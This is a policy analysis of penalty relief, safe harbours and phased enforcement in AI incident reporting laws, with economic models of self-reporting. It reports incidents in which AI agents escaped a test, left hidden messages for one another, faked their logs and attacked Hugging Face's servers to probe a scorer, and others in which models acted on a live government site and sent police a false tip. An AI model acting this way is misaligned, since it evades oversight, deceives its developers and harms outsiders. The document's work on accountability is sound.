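# Safe harbours and enforcement discretion in mandatory AI incident reporting rules

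## What AI incident reporting rules require and what a reporting company risks

An AI incident reporting rule requires certain companies that build or supply AI systems to notify a named public authority when one of those systems fails seriously. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body and distinguishes it from information sharing, the looser, ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. The European Union included reporting duties in its 2024 AI Act. California followed in 2025, New York at the end of that year and Illinois in July 2026. The White House also demanded incident reports in October 2026, though no federal statute backs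 the demand.

Regulators want companies to report candidly what went wrong, when they noticed, and which safeguard failed, but a candid report can expose a company to penalties. The company may file late because its engineers were still working out what happened. It may file on time but get the facts wrong, or file an accurate report on time that reveals it broke another rule. Those who draft or enforce reporting rules have to decide how severely to treat the company in each case, and how much of that decision to announce beforehand.

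### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty specifies who must report, what triggers a report, the deadline, who receives the report, what it must contain, and the penalty for violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, is a good example. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law based on the same template, after California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

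The Illinois duty applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and paying for a yearly outside audit, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

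The trigger is a "critical safety incident", and the Act recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

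A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control. Therefore, only the deception limb can apply before anyone is harmed.

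When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. California allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, while Illinois allows 72 hours from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A developer that investigates for a month before it is sure could meet the California deadline and miss the Illinois one by weeks. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place, but the legislature secured a 72-hour deadline starting from a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* instead describes the 72 hours as running from the company's determination that an incident occurred, which would give companies much more time to investigate before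 the deadline starts.

Illinois developers report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so the state's chief law officer receives the report directly. California developers report instead to the Office of Emergency Services, a disaster-response body. Even there, reports are not well separated from law enforcement, because the statute allows either that office or the Attorney General to pass them to the governor, the legislature, federal officials and other state agencies.

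The state laws require only the date, a short plain statement of what happened, and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Giving those reasons is awkward for a company because it must classify its own event in the statute's terms. EU rules require much more. For the most capable general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items, including the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and a root cause analysis that covers any failure or circumvention of the provider's own risk mitigations.

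Penalties back the duty to report, but they are only one of the design choices that can affect whether companies do so. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists enforcement as one of seven dimensions of such a system. Others include the anonymity of reporters and what the recipient does after a report arrives.

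### Three kinds of relief

*Phased compliance* means bringing duties or penalties into force in steps, by date, company size or type of incident. New York took this approach in its RAISE Act amendments, which delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The relief applies to every company in the class, whatever its conduct, and ends on schedule.

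*Enforcement discretion* is an enforcer's choice not to pursue, or to punish less, conduct that the law still forbids. New York's Attorney General "may" sue for a civil penalty, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. This leaves room for leniency in both the decision to sue and the size of the penalty. A company cannot count on either, because its conduct is still illegal and the next Attorney General may be stricter.

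A *safe harbour* is a legal provision that protects a person who meets stated conditions from stated consequences. A company can plead it in court. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour that would protect AI developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It argues that developers will otherwise withhold information that adds to their legal exposure.

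The California and Illinois laws let a developer declare that it will follow an equivalent federal reporting standard, once the state has designated one. The state then deems the developer compliant to the extent that it meets that standard, and failing to meet it breaches the state law. This clause spares the company a duplicate report, but it is not a safe harbour because it gives no protection to a company that reports.

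### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act contains two separate incident reporting duties. *Article 73* covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of where people use them. Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties beyond the date printed beside the article. Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's top tier of models. For these models, a Code of Practice turns the Act's phrase "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but act legal notes that the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance.

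In the United States, only California's duty to report AI incidents is in force. Counsel Stack publishes the text of the reporting section. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois. Reports under New York's law will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to a copy of the Wikipedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

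President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, named with his administration's new official term for AI, "super intelligence". Days later the task force declared that developers must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that it would not tolerate delay. The statement named no penalties, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. By 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was describing mandatory requirements as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The task force has 120 days from its creation, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations.

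| Rule | Trigger | Reporting clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Safe harbour in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | Immediately after the provider finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one; at most 15 days from awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or critical-infrastructure disruption | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | No figure in Article 73; national penalty rules under Article 99 | None |
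| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | None; the Commission states that a report is no admission of wrongdoing |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | None in the reporting section |
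| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief in one | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None in the template it shares with California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | Under the Act's penalty section | None in the reporting section |
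| White House task force demand (October 2026) | Any incident involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials and those affected; officials are still designing the process | None named | None |

The closest thing to a safe harbour is the Commission's statement that reporting is not an admission. Act legal compares this with practice under EU data protection law, where notifying a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, and doubts whether the principle will hold. The statement does not stop an authority from using the reported facts, and it does not cap a fine.

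### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 a group of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, broke out of an internal test at OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, recounts the findings of OpenAI and of METR, a research nonprofit that investigated. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left hidden messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local describes the aim as, in essence, stealing the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set, but METR judged in its August 2026 report that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

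Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI said so publicly before the end of the month.

If 20 July counts as the day of discovery, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May. METR and its partner Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when is still an open question.

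The attack did not trigger California's reporting deadline. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The office later added that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Officials could reach that view under the shared template, because the attack caused no reported death or injury and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

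The deception criterion is harder to dismiss. Agents that falsify their own logs are deceiving their developer, and a cybersecurity test is not obviously an evaluation "designed to elicit" deception. Mission Local summarises the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which implies a broader exclusion than the one in the template. The event would probably stay below the threshold on this criterion only if an official found that it did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and under SB 53 the developer makes the first judgement.

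OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The EU rules cover such an event more clearly than California's do, because the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if they cause no bodily injury. The attack was not a reportable incident under California's rules, but the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into it.

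### Control incidents, near misses and the gaps in current rules

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents. The agencies define a *control incident* as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target.

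"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an attacker plants hidden instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls this exclusion a blind spot for the organisations that are attacked. He sells security products to such organisations, but a victim does suffer the same intrusion whether or not the agent was instructed.

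Unusually, the federal agencies treat a breach of control as an incident in itself. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that it counts whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* instead defines a harm event as one that caused real-world harm and a near miss as one that could have caused harm but did not. If OpenAI's agents had reached the internet and then done nothing, the event would have been a near miss under that paper's definition and a control incident under the agencies'. The state template would probably not have required a report of it or had a name for it. Anyone who proposes protection for near-miss reports has to state which definition applies.

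GovAI finds the current rules deficient both in what they reveal and in what happens after a report. The public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, AI firms' own announcements, breached companies and government evaluators, which GovAI takes as a sign of important gaps in mandatory reporting. It recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigation of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. The EU notification illustrates the lack of follow-up, since EU law required neither an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack nor routine sharing of its lessons with other developers.

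*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues. The comparison also found no duty to report near misses, no way to combine related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The EU gap on near misses is slightly narrower than this suggests. Although a near miss alone does not trigger a report, a provider that reports a serious incident must include any connected patterns from its monitoring, and these may include data on near misses.

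There may be many missing events. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and its author puts the true figure above 80. The higher figure is one vendor's own tally and deserves caution. California's emergency office argued against a wider trigger on the grounds that a disaster agency does not need to hear about every security lapse at an AI company.

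### What a reporting company risks

Four separate risks bear on the decision to report, and a form of relief that removes one may leave the others untouched.

The penalty for a late or missing report is the easiest risk to quantify. California's ceiling of $1 million per violation equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and a smaller share for a larger company. The EU ceiling for general-purpose models is at least 3% of turnover, fifteen times that proportion. According to Morrison Foerster, the amendments to New York's law cut its ceilings by 90%. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat at most $3 million instead of $30 million. IRMI's summary of the penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report may face no fine.

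A company that reports an incident can still be penalised for the underlying violation, and the report itself may supply the proof. In Illinois, from 2028, a large frontier developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with it. An honest account of agents escaping a test environment could show that the company had broken its framework or overstated its safeguards. The Act, like SB 53, has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it applies to those public statements and does not affect the reporting duty. According to a Reuters explainer of 16 September 2026, carried by CNA, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed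 its system to commit a crime.

Companies can face private lawsuits over AI incidents even where the reporting statutes create no right to sue. Neither New York's law nor the Illinois bill gives individuals such a right, according to Fisher Phillips and to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so they cannot sue for breach of the reporting duty. But a company whose servers an agent has damaged can still sue on ordinary grounds, and Hoefer observes that a candid report would give it valuable evidence of what the developer knew and when. The National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct even though they are voluntary, and notes that they do not address legal privilege. It advises companies to run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That protects the company but may also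 make the written record less frank.

The state laws protect reporting companies most against publicity. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and their agencies must publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year. Readers may still guess which companies the summaries describe, because so few are above the computing threshold. An exemption from public records requests also does not, by itself, prevent a litigant from obtaining a report through the courts.

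A company that reports an incident can face public demands and criticism even where no penalty applies, as Anthropic did in October 2026. During testing between May and August, one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The task force responded with its public demand for immediate disclosure, and Clayton called on the company to be fully transparent and to help those affected. In a separate case, a model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic did not detect this for 72 days and notified the department in early October. The police publicly criticised the delay.

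Securities rules also require a listed company to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days after it decides that the incident is material to investors. State exemptions for confidential reports do not override this requirement. Anthropic filed for a planned public offering in October 2026 and would come under the rule once its shares are listed.

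## Deciding whether a reporting rule needs relief from penalties

Under a reporting rule, a company can be penalised for failing to report an incident and for any underlying violation that a report may reveal. The second penalty discourages the reporting that the first encourages. A report makes an inquiry into the violation almost certain, while a company that stays silent is penalised only if the authority finds out. If discovery is unlikely, a company that follows its financial interest will not report, and a heavier penalty for the underlying violation gives it more reason to stay silent.

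Whether a reporting rule needs relief from penalties depends on how likely an unreported incident is to be discovered and on the consequences of reporting it or not. Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled the choice between reporting and staying silent.

### The self-reporting model

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) start from a system without self-reporting. An authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a fine *s* on anyone it finds to have committed a harmful act. A person who cares only about average outcomes commits the act if its benefit is at least *ps*, the expected fine. The authority then offers to let anyone who admits the act pay a fixed amount *r* and avoid examination. Someone who has committed the act accepts the offer if *r* ≤ *ps*.

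Suppose the authority sets *r*, the payment for offenders who report themselves, equal to *ps*, the chance of examination multiplied by the fine. With a fine of $1 million and a one-in-five chance of examination, *r* would be $200,000. The act costs the offender $200,000 on average with or without the offer, so deterrence is unchanged. But offenders now come forward, and the authority no longer spends money on examining them. Kaplow and Shavell prove that, for any system with some chance of detection, some self-reporting scheme produces the same behaviour at a lower enforcement cost. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they swap an uncertain fine for a certain payment, and they would accept an *r* somewhat above *ps*.

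An offer of relief works only while the authority keeps examining those who report nothing. When the model includes several harmful acts of different severity, the authority in the best scheme examines people who claim to have done nothing more often than anyone else, and never examines those who admit the worst act. An AI regulator following this logic would first audit the developers that never file a report.

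The state also has to pay to process reports, so it saves money only if the examinations it avoids would have cost more than the processing. A scheme that encourages reports of trivial violations can therefore lose money.

How much work a report saves the authority depends on how it would otherwise find the offender. If agents escape a test but never leave the developer's own network, the authority has to examine the company to learn that anything happened. A report spares it that examination, though it must still examine companies that haven't reported. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, which the victim disclosed first, the authority already knows of the harm, and one admission ends the search for the culprit. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that in such cases the penalty reduction for reporting should start large and shrink as the authority gathers evidence. Reports may save no work where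 officers keep watch anyway, as police do at a roadside and as inspectors stationed permanently at a developer would.

### A worked example

A reporting duty turns silence into an offence of its own. Kaplow and Shavell point to the US law on hazardous substances, which punishes failure to report a release separately from any penalty for the release itself. Adding that second penalty, and the private costs of reporting, to their condition gives a company's choice in five quantities:

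- *F*, the penalty for the underlying violation if the authority discovers it;
- *N*, the penalty for not reporting;
- *r*, the penalty for the underlying violation after the company has reported it;
- *c*, the costs that only reporting brings, such as legal fees and lawsuits that rely on the report;
- *p*, the chance that the authority discovers an incident the company has not reported.

A company that minimises its expected costs reports when

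*r* + *c* ≤ *p*(*F* + *N*).

If a company faces an *F* of $500,000, an *N* of $1 million and a *c* of $100,000, and the rule offers no relief, *r* is also $500,000. Reporting then costs the company $600,000 for certain, while not reporting has an expected cost of $1.5 million multiplied by the chance of discovery.

| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper course |
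|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $300,000 | $600,000 | Silence |
| 0.4 | $600,000 | $600,000 | Neither |
| 0.6 | $900,000 | $600,000 | Reporting |

When the chance of discovery is 0.2, *r* must fall to $200,000 for reporting to cost no more than silence. The violation then has an expected cost of $300,000 whether the company reports it or stays silent, so this discount does not weaken deterrence. Waiving the fine altogether would weaken it, because the violation would cost only $100,000, a third of the expected cost of silence, and the company might take less care to avoid violations.

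Sometimes even a complete waiver is not enough. If the chance of discovery is below about 0.07, silence costs less on average than the $100,000 in private costs that reporting brings. Lawsuits can make those costs much larger. If a candid report would let a harmed third party win $5 million on facts it could not otherwise prove, no reduction in the fine would make reporting cheaper than silence. The company would need use protection, a bar on using the report as evidence against it in private lawsuits as well as enforcement.

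Whether relief is needed also depends on the penalty for not reporting. A provider of general-purpose models with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum EU fine of €300 million, so with a one-in-five chance of discovery, its expected fine for not reporting could reach €60 million. A discount would do much less to encourage reporting in that case, provided that companies believed the Commission would impose fines close to the maximum.

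### Better detection can replace relief

In the worked example, raising the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.4 brings the company to the point of reporting, as does cutting its fine by $300,000. Better detection also strengthens deterrence, because the violation then costs the company $600,000 instead of $300,000. An authority that can improve detection cheaply may not need to offer relief.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favour measures of this kind under the motto "trust but verify". They want whistleblower protection and independent testing alongside the reporting of harmful events. Their proposed safe harbour would protect outside researchers who test AI models, and they distinguish it from proposals to protect developers. Developers' terms of service often forbid such research, so researchers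 risk bans or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for this protection in an open letter in March 2024. In the terms of the worked example, protecting outside researchers raises *p* and does not change *r*.

Employees can disclose incidents that a developer fails to report, but the law does not always protect them. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower rules cover only violations of law. An employee may have no protection for revealing that a developer released a model in breach of its own safety policy if that policy has no legal force.

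Some incidents will still be easier to detect than others. The Hugging Face attack, the visa applications and the false homicide tip all reached outsiders who could have noticed something wrong. If a model deceives its developer during training, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs. Relief is therefore most useful for incidents that an authority can learn about only from the company, because those are the least likely to be discovered.

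### Where the model fails

Companies do not know how likely they are to be caught. Kaplow and Shavell note that some offenders underestimate the likelihood or size of the penalty, and that others do not realise they have broken a rule. A discount that would persuade a well-informed company may not persuade an optimistic one. A company also learns more after the incident, such as whether an outsider has complained. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, model offenders who receive this private information before they decide whether to report. Because an offender can wait to see how exposed it is, the option to report has value in itself. In Feess and Walzl's simplest case, the best discount shrinks as offenders differ more in their chance of being caught. With other distributions, greater differences can raise or lower the best discount, so a drafter cannot calculate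 it from a formula.

Penalties for not reporting an incident also fall on companies that did not know about it. Laube and Böhme (2016) model laws that require firms to report security breaches to an authority, which audits them to check compliance. Auditors can find an unreported breach, but in the model they cannot tell whether the firm concealed it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme find that it may be difficult to set a sanction at which the law does more good than harm, even on optimistic assumptions about the value of reporting.

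An auditor who had found the false homicide tip before Anthropic did would have faced the same puzzle. Preserved logs could help show what the company knew, which is a practical reason to adopt GovAI's recommendation on data preservation.

Reporting duties can also distort how firms divide their security spending. In an earlier model, Laube and Böhme (2015, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*) find that firms under such a duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices shift spending back towards prevention. For AI, this distortion might be tolerable at first, given how long some incidents have gone unnoticed.

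Reputation is hard to fit into the formula because both reporting and concealment can damage it. A report is certain to bring bad publicity soon, while concealment may bring much worse publicity if it is discovered later. A company about to sell shares may care more about bad news this month than about a fine in two years. Relief from penalties does little about this, as Anthropic's visa incident showed.

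The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker. An engineer may see the incident first and have to tell a manager, and lawyers and executives may then disagree about whether it is reportable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies fear of exposure, reprisal or lost reputation as a main reason why individuals do not report. This fear persists even in anonymous systems, and it can spread to a company's internal channels when the law requires a named report further up. Reducing the company's fine does not help an engineer who is afraid of being fired, so relief for companies has to come with protection for the people who supply the facts.

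### How heavy penalties produce useless reports

Instead of offering relief, a legislature could raise the penalty for failing to report. In the worked example, with a one-in-five chance of discovery and no discount, the company would report once that penalty rose from $1 million to $2.5 million. However, a higher penalty might lead to defensive reporting, in which companies report events of little value to avoid blame for not reporting them.

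*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem for banks, which must report transactions they suspect of being money laundering. A bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal, high or low, of whether the transaction is criminal. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed one, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it later proves laundering that the bank did not report, but does not fine it for needless reports.

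If the fine is low, the bank does not monitor transactions. If the fine is moderate, the bank monitors them and reports only the high-signal ones, so the government knows where to look. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, because the expected fine for leaving a low-signal transaction unreported exceeds the cost of a report. For example, if a report costs $100 and one in 10,000 unreported low-signal transactions leads to a fine, reporting them all is cheaper once the fine exceeds $1 million.

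At that point, reports give the government no information, and it prosecutes no more laundering than it would without fines. Society is worse off, because banks have paid for useless monitoring and paperwork. Takáts concludes that legislators should lower the fine rather than raise it as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates harder, which by itself raises the expected penalty for a missed report.

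The evidence is mixed. Takáts shows that US banks' reports multiplied between 1996 and 2004 while prosecutions declined after 1999, but the decline may have had other causes. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) find in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

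The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that cannot tell whether an event is reportable. Suppose that filing costs $10,000 in staff time, the event involves no other violation, and the chance of discovery is again one in five. With a $1 million penalty for not reporting, the developer saves money by reporting any event that has at least a 5% chance of counting as an incident. A $2.5 million penalty lowers that threshold to 2%. Cutting *r* to $200,000 has no effect on these doubtful events, because there is no underlying violation to forgive. Relief can therefore encourage reports of real violations without prompting as many unnecessary reports as a higher penalty would.

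A flood of reports is less likely in AI than in banking for two reasons. Few developers are covered and the state laws set a high threshold for harm, so an agency could probably read every report it received. A report can also contain much more information than the yes-or-no signal in Takáts's model, especially under the EU rules, which call for a root cause analysis. The risk would grow if legislators extended the duty to near misses and kept the same penalties.

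Takáts's remedies include lower fines, a fee for each report, and a period without fines for banks with good reporting records. A fee makes companies think before filing, but it would be a strange choice for AI because critics of the current rules want more reports.

### Learning from incidents and punishing them

A regulator may want incident reports to help prevent failures or to hold someone responsible for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that few systems in the nine safety-critical industries it compares serve both aims, because the aims tend to require opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them for what they report. The paper suggests that a government with both aims may need separate systems, such as a protected voluntary channel for learning and a channel for citizens' complaints that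 can lead to audits.

Its main example of a learning system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed the system to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to regulate them. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975.

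Railways copied the design and kept NASA as the operator, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Legal protection alone did not make the scheme trusted or useful. According to the paper, AI developers probably would not cooperate as airlines did, because they compete with each other, and AI has almost none of the labour unions that help run some aviation programmes.

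The paper distinguishes between voluntary and mandatory reporting when it discusses relief. Voluntary systems commonly offer limited protection from liability. The paper cites a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which a litigant obtains an opponent's documents. For mandatory systems, it suggests that penalties for failing to report may be effective. These lessons come from existing practice, mostly American, and the paper does not calculate whether the benefits of any particular system exceed its costs.

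Current AI laws make reporting mandatory, but learning from the reports also depends on firms being candid. In Illinois, each report goes to an agency that could learn from it and to the Attorney General, who could sue over it. Bommasani and colleagues describe reporting as a source of information from which regulation can start, without necessarily placing further requirements on firms. That aim is easier to achieve if whoever first reads a report cannot also take legal action over it. One option would be to attach penalties only to a duty to report severe harm, and to collect near-miss reports through a separate, protected channel. The nine-industry paper finds a consensus that authorities should not punish people who report their own near misses, since nobody came to harm.

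### The case against relief

The simplest objection to relief is that companies are already legally required to report. Hit-and-run laws punish drivers who fail to report an accident they caused, and legislators do not usually reduce the penalty for causing the accident because the driver stayed and reported it. If a reporting duty produces too few reports, opponents of relief would enforce it more strictly rather than reward companies for obeying the law.

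Some evidence supports them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites research by Kesari (2023), who found that a duty to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that tightened the rule to close this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by about 13%, which reducing penalties could not have achieved.

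The same paper reports an estimate that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database. This shows how heavily the regulator relies on mandatory reports, but not the capture rate, which is the share of reportable incidents that manufacturers report.

Relief can also be unfair to competitors. A discount reduces the legal penalty for a developer that neglected safeguards but gives nothing to one that spent heavily on them. If the discount is too generous, companies may come to see prompt reporting as a cheaper alternative to preventing incidents.

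Kaplow and Shavell offer a partial answer. A company that reports a violation and pays the expected penalty for silence receives no reward, because it would have paid the same amount on average anyway. They also thought that discounts in practice were often too small, even where punishment was far from certain. But their argument assumes that detection is expensive. So few AI developers fall under the state laws that a well-staffed authority could examine each of them regularly, which would be impossible for a regulator that oversees thousands of banks or factories.

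A legislature that can fund such an authority has good reason to improve detection first and then see which incidents still go unreported. It will have more trouble with events that leave traces only in a developer's own records, and with companies that fear a private lawsuit more than a fine. More inspections may help uncover those events, but they do not reduce the risk that a candid report will be used against the company in court.

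## Choosing when duties and penalties begin

Hardly anyone is ready to comply with a reporting rule on the day it becomes law. Companies have to teach their engineers to recognise a reportable incident and decide who signs the report. The authority has to publish a form, set up a secure way to receive it, and hire people who can understand the reports. Phased compliance gives both sides time to prepare, but the authority learns less about incidents that happen in the meantime and may never learn of some.

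### Four ways to phase in a rule

A legislature can delay the reporting duty itself, which gives companies time to prepare without facing penalties for not reporting. The authority receives no mandatory reports during the delay, and it can't later require reports about incidents from that period unless the law applies retroactively. Delaying the duty makes most sense when the office that will receive the reports doesn't exist yet.

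A second method is to start the reporting duty on time but delay the penalties. Willing companies report, and the authority can test its reporting form on real incidents. The authority loses reports from companies that would have filed only under threat of a fine, and the number lost depends on which penalty lawmakers suspend. The company in the earlier example faces $500,000 for an underlying violation, $1 million for not reporting it, and $100,000 in private costs if it does report. If the grace period covers only the fine for not reporting, the company has no financial reason to report, because reporting costs $600,000 while silence costs at most $500,000, even when discovery is certain.

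Suppose the authority instead keeps the fine for failing to report and suspends the fine for the underlying violation when a company reports it. Reporting then costs $100,000, which is cheaper than silence once the chance of discovery exceeds about 7%. A grace period meant to encourage reports should therefore forgive clumsy or self-incriminating ones and keep some penalty for deliberate silence. Suspending the fine for the violation also weakens deterrence of the violation itself, so this relief should be short.

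The drafter must also decide whether companies can be penalised after the grace period for incidents they left unreported during it. If penalties depend on when a company discovered an incident, it can never be penalised for failing to report one it discovered during the grace period. If the law treats an unreported incident as a continuing breach, the company becomes liable on the first day of enforcement, which gives it a reason to report the incident before then.

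Legislatures can also stagger a rule by company size. Small firms get longer to prepare and can copy larger firms' procedures, but the authority doesn't receive their reports in the meantime. That gap is acceptable in many industries, but in AI, revenue is a poor guide to danger. A developer with few customers can still train a model above the Illinois computing threshold, and an agent that escapes from a small developer can do as much damage as one that escapes from a larger company.

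The fourth method staggers the duty by type of incident. Lawmakers could begin with deaths and serious injuries, which are easy to recognise, and add control incidents and near misses once companies and officials agree on what those are. The authority would lose early warnings in the meantime, although near misses are also the events most likely to prompt defensive reporting. Under US health privacy rules, hospitals must report a data breach affecting 500 or more people within 60 days, but they may log smaller breaches and submit them once a year. An AI law could reduce the loss of early warnings by requiring a similar yearly log of near misses at first and shortening the deadline later.

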